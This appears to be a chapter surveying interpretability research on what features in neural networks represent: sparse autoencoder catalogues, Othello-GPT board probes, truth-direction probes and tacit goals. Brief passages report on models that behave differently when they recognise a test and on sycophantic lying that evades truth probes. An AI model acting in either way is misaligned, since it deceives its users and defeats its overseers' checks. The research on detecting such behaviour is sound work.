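Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned in 2024 whether there was a correct list of features to find. Researchers often wrote as if a model were a large collection of directions, each standing for one simple concept, so that a long enough list would describe the whole model. Smith thinks "simple concept" has no clear sense here. "Dog" could be simple or a compound of all the breeds, and "greyhound" could be simpler than "dog" or less simple. Making the list longer doesn't help to settle this, because a long enough list could have a separate feature for every example in the data.

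One of his examples is a model that represents three shapes (circle, square and triangle) in three colours (red, green and blue). A dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, or nine, one for each combination.

Suppose the model represents a blue square by adding a direction for blue to a direction for square, and that all six directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The dictionary of six rebuilds these activations perfectly with two features, each with an activation of 1, so the older penalty is $2\lambda$. The dictionary of nine also rebuilds them perfectly, but with one feature that points midway between "blue" and "square". Its activation is $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. If the dictionary has room for nine features, training will favour them. With TopK, both dictionaries do equally well when $k$ is 2, but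 only the dictionary of nine can rebuild the activations when $k$ is 1. The researcher's settings can therefore determine which features the method finds, even though the model is the same.

Six separate colour and shape features describe this model better. They capture how the model builds its activations, and they would still work for a green triangle if none had appeared in the autoencoder's training data. The list also stays manageable, since a hundred colours and a hundred shapes need 200 features if listed separately but 10,000 if listed in combination. Smith compares the list of combinations to that of a character in a Borges story, who gives every number its own name and so never has a number system.

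The example is a strong objection to the method, but it doesn't show that there is no correct catalogue, because we assumed there was one when we described the model. A real model might not have a single correct catalogue. If one later neuron responded to anything blue and another only to blue squares, each catalogue would better describe a different part of the model.

Smith's other argument is that a feature's meaning depends on its use in the network. While studying how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, he found features that seemed to record whether a noun was singular or plural. The examples that activated them most strongly suggested something much more specific. Similarly, a model might keep a count of how many times it has repeated some internal step. That count would have a clear role, but it would not correspond to anything in the text, so nobody could identify it by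 looking at the text alone. (Smith also doubts that everything a model knows has a feature of its own.)

This is close to Cummins's view of function, on which a part can do different things for different capacities of a system. That is a good reason not to expect one short label to cover every use of a feature, though the feature may still have a definite role in each use.

### How features get their labels

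Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Since a dictionary can have many thousands of features, they often have a language model do this. Leask and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-4o-mini passages that activated a feature to different degrees and asked it to describe what the passages had in common.

Paulo and Belrose scored labels with a test in which a language model receives a feature's label and tries to tell 100 passages that activate the feature from 100 that don't. The average score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5.

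The examples that activate a feature most strongly can be a misleading sample. For example, the label "Arabic script" fits its feature much less well when the feature is barely active. Labels can also depend on the choice of text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) cites a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that explanations of neurons changed when researchers used a different dataset.

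A label that correctly describes when something is active may leave out what it does. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in a Llama model that pushes the output towards "John", both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention John.

In the most worrying test, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*) trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, following an earlier experiment by Heap and colleagues. Labels for the resulting features could still get high scores. No training had selected these features for anything, and the model could do nothing useful that they might contribute to. A high score therefore shows only that a label predicts well when a feature is active, which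 is not enough to establish either a selected function or a role function.

### Evidence that features recur

Gerasimov and colleagues also produced some of the best evidence that separate training runs find many of the same features. They trained 96 autoencoders on the ordinary, trained GPT-2, with 16,384 features each and different seeds. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% in at most 5%. These percentages are not directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues studied a different model and used a looser standard for matching features, which ignored the encoder.

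Removing the stable features, those that kept reappearing, damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their being active less often. Stable features tended to concern phrases and grammatical constructions, while unstable ones more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. In the GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, so this test can detect a failure that label scores miss.

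Researchers can make dictionaries agree more by changing the method, though this sometimes makes the dictionaries less accurate. With the older penalty, 81% of the features for GPT-2 were stable and almost none were unstable, but the dictionary captured about 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, treat agreement between seeds as the main test of a method. They calculate the best feature activations for each input separately, instead of training an encoder to estimate them in one step. On four small language and image models, the average similarity between matched directions was 0.84, which was 17.6% above the average for six existing methods but only 1.9% above the best of them. On artificial data with known true features, dictionaries that agreed with one another were usually closer to the truth. *Stable and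 Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses Paulo and Belrose's measure to test a new training method.

Requiring agreement between seeds is sensible, but as Choi and colleagues recognise, agreement doesn't prove that the features are right. A method that always made the same mistake would also produce perfect agreement. Nor does agreement settle how finely to divide features. In one of their smaller dictionaries, a single feature responded to golden retrievers. In a dictionary four times as large, it corresponded to six features, for such things as fur, tails and puppies. Two older methods produced less agreement between seeds but kept almost the same retriever feature at both sizes.

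Some features seem to recur more widely. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues that found corresponding features in language models with different architectures. Dictionaries of different sizes also share many features. In the comparison by Leask and colleagues, 879 of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary had a close match in the dictionary half its size.

All these comparisons concern vehicles, so even if two dictionaries contained exactly the same direction, researchers could still disagree about whether it represents Arabic script or the prospect of an Arabic character. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also tests whether removing a feature and removing its match have the same effect on the model. In the image model DINOv2, the share of matches that passed this test rose between the sixth and eleventh layers. This result is evidence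 that the matched features have the same role. It is still an open question whether a feature that passes would also keep its name in the other dictionary.

### Unstable methods and missing features

Autoencoders may find different features each time because they search poorly, so their disagreement does not establish that there are no features to find. Choi and colleagues made an artificial dataset in which they built every activation from about 9,000 known directions. A TopK autoencoder recovered these directions very badly, with an average similarity of only 0.23, while their own method recovered them almost perfectly.

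Disagreement can also arise because single directions are the wrong thing to look for. Gerasimov and colleagues found that although unstable features rarely reappeared individually, together they occupied much the same region of the activation space each time. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same flat field with no axis in common, if one measures distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west. To see whether this could explain the instability, the researchers created artificial data with 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds consistently found nearly all of the other 80, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

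In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about curves. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the days of the week form a loop. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from typical Wednesday values to typical Thursday values, the model's output also changed gradually, so the model seems to use this arrangement. An autoencoder has to cover the loop with separate directions, and it can do so in several equally good ways. On this account, different seeds give different but valid dictionaries. This would also explain why changing one feature often has erratic effects, since the change pushes the activations off the curve, and why researchers can mislabel a feature when they examine it alone.

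If this is right, there may be a fact about the loop but none about which individual features a model has. Choosing between dictionaries would then be more like choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius than like choosing between Dennett's rival interpretations of Ella. Bhalla and colleagues don't show that all instability has this source, and some of it surely comes from poor searches. But if there were nothing stable to find, a trained model should look like one with random weights, and GPT-2 clearly does not.

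### Where the leading groups stood in late 2026

By the end of 2026, two of the groups that had done most to develop the method no longer had a complete catalogue of features as their main goal. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which includes Smith, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described a project on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He said that near-complete understanding had been no use for the project, and that subtracting the difference in activations between two prompts had worked.

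Anthropic's team made a similar change. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had turned to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction. His reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down. These are reasons to doubt that a full catalogue is the most useful project at present, but they are little evidence about whether one is possible.

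A June note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool, but the company has also developed an alternative. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. This avoids a fixed dictionary, but rival descriptions remain a problem. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

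Other researchers have gone back to studying neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models can be described briefly and their activity predicted. Nick Cammarata, their colleague at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The last layer of one well-known image model had seemed too mixed up to interpret, but when a better architecture was trained on the same data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

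If neurons are the right units, the seed of an autoencoder no longer matters, because the neurons are part of the model. Researchers would still have to say what each neuron represents. The neuron that pushes a Llama model towards outputting "John" might represent the name, or only that the token "John" is likely to come next.

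## Whether experiments can narrow down what a feature represents

Rival labels for a feature often imply different predictions, so an experiment can favour one over another. New evidence has already changed researchers' minds about what an internal state represents, both in a network that continues games of Othello and in the search for a direction in language models that represents truth.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

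Two people play Othello on an eight-by-eight board, one with black discs and the other with white. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can affect squares on the far side of the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, and the model was given no information about the rules, the colours or the existence of a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well.

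Li and colleagues tested whether the model represented the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, was wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% it got on a copy of the network with random weights. A non-linear probe, which had an extra layer, was wrong 1.7% of the time on the trained network and about 25% on the random one. They concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially non-linear way.

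They also checked whether the model uses this information. They picked a square and repeatedly adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. The model's predictions then mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board, averaging 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

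However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that a flexible probe, rather than the model, computed the board. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes the extreme case of a probe so powerful that it extracts the list of moves and works out the position from scratch.

While looking for another explanation, Nanda noticed neurons that were active on every other move. One of them seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when the move number was odd, and to the opposite colours when it was even. Black normally makes the odd-numbered moves, so he tried labelling each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that a linear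 probe was right up to 99.6% of the time with these labels, but never more than 75% of the time with black and white.

A little algebra explains the gap. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $s$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then

$$\text{the disc is black exactly when } m \times s = 1$$

A linear probe can add $m$ and $s$ but cannot multiply them. If black and white discs are equally common on each player's turn, $m$ alone carries no information about whether a disc is black. Nanda guesses that the non-linear probe extracted both facts and combined them itself.

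The new labels also made it much easier to change the board. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the activations, which produced 0.10 mistakes per position, about as few as the more complicated method. They could also remove a disc by adding the "empty" direction, with only 0.02 mistakes per position.

### Whether "mine" is truer than "black"

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" and "yours" into "black" and "white", or the reverse. Both descriptions are therefore true of the information in the activations as a whole, and Li and colleagues were right that the model tracks the board.

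The labels "black" and "mine" give different meanings to the same direction. If the direction meant "black", a black disc should give it the same sign whichever player is about to move. Nanda trained a linear probe only on positions with the same player to move, and it was nearly perfect on them. On the other player's turns, it still worked reasonably well, but only after he reversed its answers. So "black" is the wrong label for this direction, not just a less convenient one than "mine".

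Reading the feature as "mine" also makes the rest of the network simpler to explain. If every disc changes colour, the legal moves for black become the legal moves for white, so a model that tracks "mine" can use the same rule on every turn. Nanda and colleagues found parts of the network that pick out only one player's earlier moves, as one would expect if the model works this way.

They are cautious about simplicity, however. Suppose a network that computes gravitational forces has a neuron whose activation is the square of a distance. The neuron could be a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, and they suggest that what counts as natural "may be in the eye of the beholder". That is fair for the gravity example, where both descriptions fit every activation, but not for the Othello direction, where one of the labels has the wrong sign on half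 the moves.

A *linear* probe's success is weaker evidence than it may seem. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, created artificial data from two hidden numbers and passed it through networks with random weights. Once a network had about 100 features, a linear probe could recover the hidden numbers almost perfectly, even though the network was untrained. They recommend also predicting the features from the hidden numbers, to measure how much of the features' variation the hidden numbers explain. In wider networks, the hidden numbers explained about 20% of the variation when the weights were random and 99% when the weights were trained with a penalty on large values.

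In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) offers another check, which is to measure how well a classifier can do from the input alone. For Othello, Garg trained classifiers on simple facts about the moves, including who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but not which discs had changed colour. These classifiers were right about black, white and empty 80% of the time. The linear black-and-white probe scored only 74%, so its score was no evidence that the model had computed the board state. When the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead, the classifiers scored 81% and the linear probe 99%. The probe closed 92% of the gap between the classifiers and a perfect score, which is good evidence that the model computes the colour changes.

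Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the finding in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on the game and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that using a separate probe for every square and colour ignores that squares and colours are distinct concepts, and looks for what the probes have in common. This adds detail to the "mine" and "yours" account without contradicting it.

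The new label may still need refining. Nanda and colleagues counted black discs as "mine" on odd-numbered moves and white discs as "mine" on even-numbered ones. This is almost the same as "belongs to the player about to move", but Othello players sometimes have no legal move and must pass, after which the numbering and the turns no longer match. The list of moves doesn't mark passes, yet Garg found that the model still predicts a legal move 98.67% of the time after a pass, so it is probably not just counting moves. Researchers could test a probe separately on positions that follow a pass to see which of the two properties the direction follows.

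### The search for a truth direction

If a direction in a language model stood for truth, researchers could use it to detect when the model is producing a statement that it internally represents as false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built an early probe for this. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" and "Ice sinks in water due to its higher density". They trained a small neural network to use a language model's activations to classify the sentences as true or false. They tested it on a topic left out of its training, so that it could not succeed by learning about, say, cities. Its average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model.

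In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment with a larger model and got similar results. They then tried negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy on scientific facts fell from about 82% to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some property that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in general.

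One candidate for what the probes track is whether a sentence would be true without the word "not". A probe that tracked this property as well as the original probes tracked truth would be right on about 18% of negated sentences. The actual scores were roughly halfway between 18% and chance, so the probes seem to have picked up a mixture of properties.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, presented a stronger case for a truth direction. Their main method finds the direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. In one test, they computed it from number comparisons and used it to classify translations between Spanish and English, with 97% accuracy. Garg later gave the same task to a classifier that saw only the wording, and it scored 49%, no better than chance. The wording of number comparisons doesn't help to identify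 correct translations, so the direction-based classifier must have used information that the model had added.

But this success depended on the training data, in which the comparisons included both "larger than" and "smaller than". When Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on "larger than" alone and tested it on "smaller than", it was right only 7% of the time for a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% for one with 70 billion. A probe trained on plain sentences about cities scored 75% on their negations for the smaller model and 37% for the larger one. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence about cities scored at least 96% on negated translations.

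### Why negation reverses the answer

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation that later papers have built on. As Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise it, models have a general truth direction and another that is sensitive to whether a sentence is negated. In a simplified form, the activation for a statement is

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \boldsymbol{\mu} + \tau\,\mathbf{t}_G + \tau p\,\mathbf{t}_P$$

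Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is an average activation, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. $\mathbf{t}_G$ is the general truth direction and $\mathbf{t}_P$ is the one sensitive to negation. The product $\tau p$ is 1 if the statement would be true without any "not" and −1 if it would be false.

In plain sentences, $p$ is always 1, so the two directions rise and fall together and a probe learns their sum. If they are at right angles, the probe's score for a negated sentence is then

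$$\tau\left(\|\mathbf{t}_G\|^2-\|\mathbf{t}_P\|^2\right)$$

When $\mathbf{t}_P$ is longer than $\mathbf{t}_G$, this has the wrong sign and the probe systematically gives the wrong answer. The mathematics is the same as in Othello, where the probe for one player's turns also gave reversed answers on the other player's turns. In both cases, researchers could not tell two properties apart in the situations they had studied, and found the difference when they reversed one of the properties.

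What a probe detects can also depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe trained on simple facts was nearly perfect on them from the fourth layer onwards. Between the fourth and tenth layers, it got almost every negated fact backwards, but in the middle layers it worked well on both. Perhaps the early layers encode that "the earth" and "orbits the sun" go together, and only later layers take account of the "not". If so, "truth" is the wrong label for the direction in the sixth layer, though it may be right for the one in the middle layers.

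Other recent work suggests that even the later layers have no single direction for every kind of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models have some very general truth directions and others that apply only to particular subjects. Probes carried over well between most kinds of statement, including definitions, ethics and fiction. But they failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and this is one of the main things people want a lie detector to catch. Training a model to be a chat assistant moved its representation of sycophantic lying further from those of other kinds of lying.

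*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares a single truth direction with a probe that can use all of a model's activations. Among small models, the full probe outperformed the single direction by more when the model could produce fewer of the relevant facts. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) is more sceptical and argues that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) identify three mistaken assumptions behind existing probes and propose a probe with more than two possible outputs. This is sensible, because a probe limited to "true" and "false" will assign one of them even to a statement the model has no information about.

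*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) also offers a plausible account of why such a direction would be useful to a model that only predicts text. It studies data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones. A very small model first memorised individual facts and then, much later in training, learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions of the text that followed. However, this account also makes "the writer is reliable" a plausible label for the direction, because the writer's reliability helps the model predict the next statement, and the truth of the last statement is evidence of that reliability.

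### When "true" and "widely believed" nearly coincide

Friedman and Duede raise the same difficulty about labels such as "reasonable" and "widely believed by experts", which may apply to nearly the same sentences as "true" in any dataset. Suppose popular opinion is correct about 950 of the 1,000 statements in a test set. A probe that tracks only popular opinion will still classify 95% of the statements correctly as true or false.

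A perfect truth probe would score 100%, but real probes are not perfect. Suppose one probe tracks truth and another tracks popular opinion, and each is right about its own property 85% of the time, regardless of the statement. On the full test set, the first scores 85% for truth. The second scores

$$0.95\times 0.85 + 0.05\times 0.15 = 0.815$$

or 81.5%. A researcher who had only one of these scores could not tell which kind of probe had produced it. On the 50 statements where truth and opinion disagree, though, the truth probe would be right 85% of the time and the opinion probe only 15%. It makes sense to collect more statements of this kind instead of making the whole test set bigger.

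| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Accepted by experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ice sinks in water | No | No | No |
| Bats are blind | No | Yes | No |
| Venus takes longer to spin once than to orbit the Sun | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4,817 × 39 = 187,863 | Yes | Nobody has an opinion | Nobody has an opinion |

The statements about bats and Venus separate truth from popular opinion, but not from expert opinion. Separating it from expert opinion is much harder, because researchers rely on experts to label the statements. If the experts are wrong, the label will usually be wrong too, and a probe that tracks truth will appear to have made a mistake.

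One way to separate truth from expert opinion is to test a probe on sums that nobody has ever done. A calculator can label them, and the model can't have picked up an expert's opinion about them from its training data. This test only helps if the model can do the arithmetic, and a probe that succeeds on sums may not track truth in history or medicine. The feature could still represent "what an expert would say after checking", which gives the same answer as "true" whenever the check works.

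### Properties that no available input separates

If two properties agree on every input the researchers can try, their labels are identical, so a probe has the same accuracy for both. A larger probe or a better training method cannot change this. Intervening on the feature doesn't help either if both interpretations of it predict the same output after every change.

Researchers can sometimes separate properties that occurred together in training by making an unusual input. If every cow in a network's training photographs stood on grass, for example, they can test it with a photograph of a cow on sand. Levinstein and Herrmann did something similar when they added "not" to sentences about science.

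The coin tester in Panama is different because quarters and quarter-balboas put it into the same state. No experiment on its internal workings could show that it represents one and not the other.

Language models are often in the same position, because they receive only text. "My brother is asleep" may be true when one user types it and false when another does, but if the rest of the prompt is the same, the activations are too. An internal state can then track whether the text makes it likely that the brother is asleep, but not whether he is. A model can do better with "Paris is in France" because its training data contained a lot of evidence about Paris. But if that same evidence had all been misleading, the activations would have been the same and the statement would have been false. We can say that the direction would still have stood for truth in that situation, and would have misrepresented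 the statement, only if something other than the activations fixes its meaning, such as the training history or how people use the model.

### What interventions add and how they mislead

Marks and Tegmark went beyond probing and tested whether models use their truth direction. Changing activations along this direction could change whether a model treated a statement as true or false. This is evidence that the direction affects the output, but the result might be the same if the direction represented "widely believed" rather than "true".

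A more specific intervention could help show whether the direction stands for truth or popular opinion. Researchers could ask a model whether bats are blind and whether most people think so, then see how changing the direction affects each answer. If the direction stands for truth, the first answer should change much more than the second, but if it stands for popular opinion, the second should change at least as much as the first. Two labels that fit a probe's results equally well can therefore lead to different predictions about the rest of the model.

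Researchers often erase a property by removing the part of the activations that lies along its direction, but this can also erase another property. Suppose a model has separate directions for truth and popular opinion, at right angles to each other. Each statement is at 1 or −1 along each direction, and the two values match for 95% of true statements and 95% of false ones. True statements then average 1 for truth and 0.9 for opinion, and false ones average −1 and −0.9. Subtracting the false average from the true one, as Marks and Tegmark do, gives the direction (2, 1.8), which is almost as much about opinion as about truth.

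Now suppose researchers erase this supposed truth direction:

| Statement | Position before (truth, opinion) | Position after |
|---|---|---|
| True and widely believed | (1, 1) | (−0.05, 0.06) |
| True but not widely believed | (1, −1) | (0.94, −1.05) |

Both properties have almost disappeared in the first case and are nearly intact in the second. The model's answers will probably get worse, but that could be because the model was using truth or because it was using opinion. For this sort of reason, Kumar and colleagues warned in 2022 that probes are unreliable for removing concepts, and Harding requires an erasure to leave other properties alone.

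Researchers can again solve this by finding statements on which the properties disagree. If the properties agreed only half the time, the difference between the averages would be (2, 0), which is the truth direction. Erasure can also be informative when researchers apply it more carefully. For example, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses it to separate general truth directions from ones that apply only to certain subjects.

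Activation patching can also fail by producing the expected output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues described this problem in work that Williams and colleagues list among the significant critiques of the field.

A network with two neurons can show how this happens. The first neuron is 1 when a property is present and −1 when it is absent, but it doesn't affect the rest of the network. The second neuron affects the output but is always 0 in normal use. Swapping either neuron's activation between two inputs therefore doesn't change the output.

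But suppose a researcher patches the diagonal direction, which is an equal mixture of both neurons. The original input has activations (−1, 0), and the other input has (1, 0). Replacing the part that lies along the diagonal gives

$$(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$$

The second neuron is now at 1 and the output changes, even though the network never uses the property. The output would change in the same way if the diagonal direction encoded the property and the network used it.

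Nanda had a related worry about the first Othello interventions, because repeatedly adjusting activations until a probe gives the desired answer can easily push a model into an unnatural state. Li and colleagues themselves describe a case where they changed the colour of a disc in one layer and the next layer changed it back. The change lasted only after they repeated it in later layers.

The case for "mine" and "yours" holds up despite this worry because not all the evidence comes from interventions. Nanda's neuron and the parts that pick out one player's moves show the same pattern without any intervention. The researchers also compared the "empty" direction for each square with what the first layer adds to the activations after a move there. The two were nearly opposite, with an average similarity of −0.86, as they should be if one means "empty" and the other means "someone has played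 here". This comparison uses only the model's weights, so its result cannot be a side effect of pushing the activations somewhere unusual.

### How much of the disjunction problem remains

Experiments can also make some disjunctive labels less plausible. The Othello probes become less accurate late in a game. Suppose the direction for a square indicates "mine" when the disc there is the opponent's. Someone could insist that the direction means "mine, or yours in certain crowded positions" and is therefore correct.

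The way the model uses the direction counts against this. When Nanda and colleagues altered the board late in the game, the model's predictions still followed the altered board, with 0.11 mistakes per position compared with 1.99 when they made no change. So later layers seem to treat "mine" in the usual way even in crowded positions. If the disc is really the opponent's, this will tend to produce illegal moves. The label "mine" explains why, since the model has the wrong colour for that square. The longer label implies that the model has everything right, which leaves the illegal move unexplained. (The evidence is not perfect, because late in the game the model often finds the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board, and may partly rely on a simpler method.)

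This answers the disjunction problem better than counting how often each label fits, but it assumes that an illegal move is a failure. The standard that makes it one comes from the legal games used in training, or from people who want the model to play by the rules, not from anything in the activations.

Some rival labels remain even if everyone accepts that standard. The rules of Othello ensure that "a disc of the player about to move" and "a disc that can form the far end of a trap" apply to the same discs in every position. The labels could apply to different discs in a game with different rules, but the model has learned nothing about such a game, so its response might not reveal what the direction meant in Othello. Researchers can predict or change the model's moves equally well with either label.

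The remaining ambiguity about truth could matter more. "True" and "what experts would say" give the same answer for nearly every statement that researchers can label, so a probe that tracked either one would catch ordinary falsehoods. The two would give different answers if a model had worked out something that the experts had wrong. People would then most want to know which one the probe was tracking, but they would have no correct label to test it against.

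## Whether explaining a network requires giving it reasons

Even a perfect truth probe would reveal only what a model takes to be true, whereas we usually explain what people do by what they want as well. Someone takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Dennett thinks such explanations capture patterns that we would miss even with a complete record of causes, as the scientists did who traced every pulse between his two black boxes. Many interpretability researchers instead expect to find a model's beliefs and goals, if it has any, among its internal states once they understand the mechanism well enough.

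### Goals that no feature stands for

That expectation assumes that whatever guides a system has its own symbol or state inside it. Dennett attacked this assumption in "Styles of Mental Representation", and Lewis Smith applied his argument to neural networks in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. A system represents something explicitly if a functionally relevant part of it contains an item that stands for that thing. A cell in a spreadsheet is an explicit representation, and so is a direction in a model's activations that stands for Arabic script. A system represents something tacitly if it has no such item but has complex dispositions that amount to knowing or pursuing that thing.

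Dennett argues that some knowledge has to be tacit. Suppose we explain how a chess player finds a legal move by saying that she has a picture of the board in her head. She still has to find a legal move on the imagined board, which is much the same problem. We could give her an explicit rule about knights, but she would also have to know how to apply it. At some point, the explanation has to reach a mechanism that does the right thing without consulting another picture or rule.

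Smith's main example is the game-playing program AlphaZero. It uses a neural network to evaluate positions, and researchers may be able to read some facts about a position's strength from that network. But much of AlphaZero's skill comes from searching through possible continuations. Suppose it prefers one move to another because a search 200 moves deep led to better positions on average. Some variable must record which move it chose, but the reason for the choice may appear only in the search as a whole.

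This matters for a proposal to make AI safe by listing all of a model's features and checking whether any are dangerous. The list could leave out a goal that the model pursues very effectively. A bacterium, for example, has many separate behaviours that together are good at spreading its genes, though nothing inside it represents that aim. Smith accepts that researchers can find explicit goals where they exist, but he objects to concluding that a model doesn't have a goal because the list doesn't contain it.

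This is a strong argument against treating a list of features as an explanation, but a full causal account contains much more than such a list. AlphaZero searches ahead and plays the move with the best expected result, so a correct description of its algorithm includes the goal, even though no single feature does. The bacterium is a harder case for the mechanist. Its behaviours need not share any step that compares outcomes, so a perfect description of each one would not explain why they all favour reproduction. A biologist would explain this by natural selection and Dennett by a free-floating rationale, neither of which describes how the bacterium works now.

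### Keeping a log of a system's thoughts

The opposite programme is to work out a system's beliefs and goals from facts about its computation. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers need to identify propositional attitudes, such as belief and desire, towards something that can be true or false. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because a model whose features for "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because a model that represents a war might believe that one has started or have war as its goal.

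His central challenge, which he calls thought logging, is to build a system that lists a network's attitudes over time, given the facts about its computation and perhaps its surroundings. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A fuller log would also link each attitude to the network's reasons for it and to the mechanism responsible.

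The idea comes from a thought experiment the philosopher David Lewis published in 1974. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and trying to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Davidson had set a similar task in which the interpreter knows only how the person behaves. Nobody has complete knowledge of a human brain, but Chalmers points out that researchers can come close to it with a neural network.

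Researchers still need a way to get from facts about a network's causal structure to its beliefs and goals, and current methods go only part of the way. Meng and colleagues found the layers that mattered most when a language model completed a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, and edited them so that it answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when a prompt began with Rome and asked for its tower, the model did not name the Eiffel Tower, although someone who believed the tower was there would have. Probes have to be trained on right answers, and nobody has those for a model's goals. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts rather than beliefs or goals, and some of their features may not even be concepts. For example, Anthropic found a feature that is active when a model flatters people, but a model can flatter people without having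 a concept of flattery.

Feng and colleagues have come closer to reading whole propositions. They trained some probes to find names and countries in a model's activations, and another to detect which name the model had linked to which country. Together, the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." The method works for simple facts about small artificial worlds, but not yet for goals.

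Chalmers can accept most of what Smith says about tacit goals. He thinks a system can have attitudes even if beliefs and desires are not basic parts of its architecture. He is also willing to say that a thermostat aims at a certain temperature, in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. An entry in the log could therefore describe what the whole system is doing, but researchers could not then produce it just by finding a feature and reading its label.

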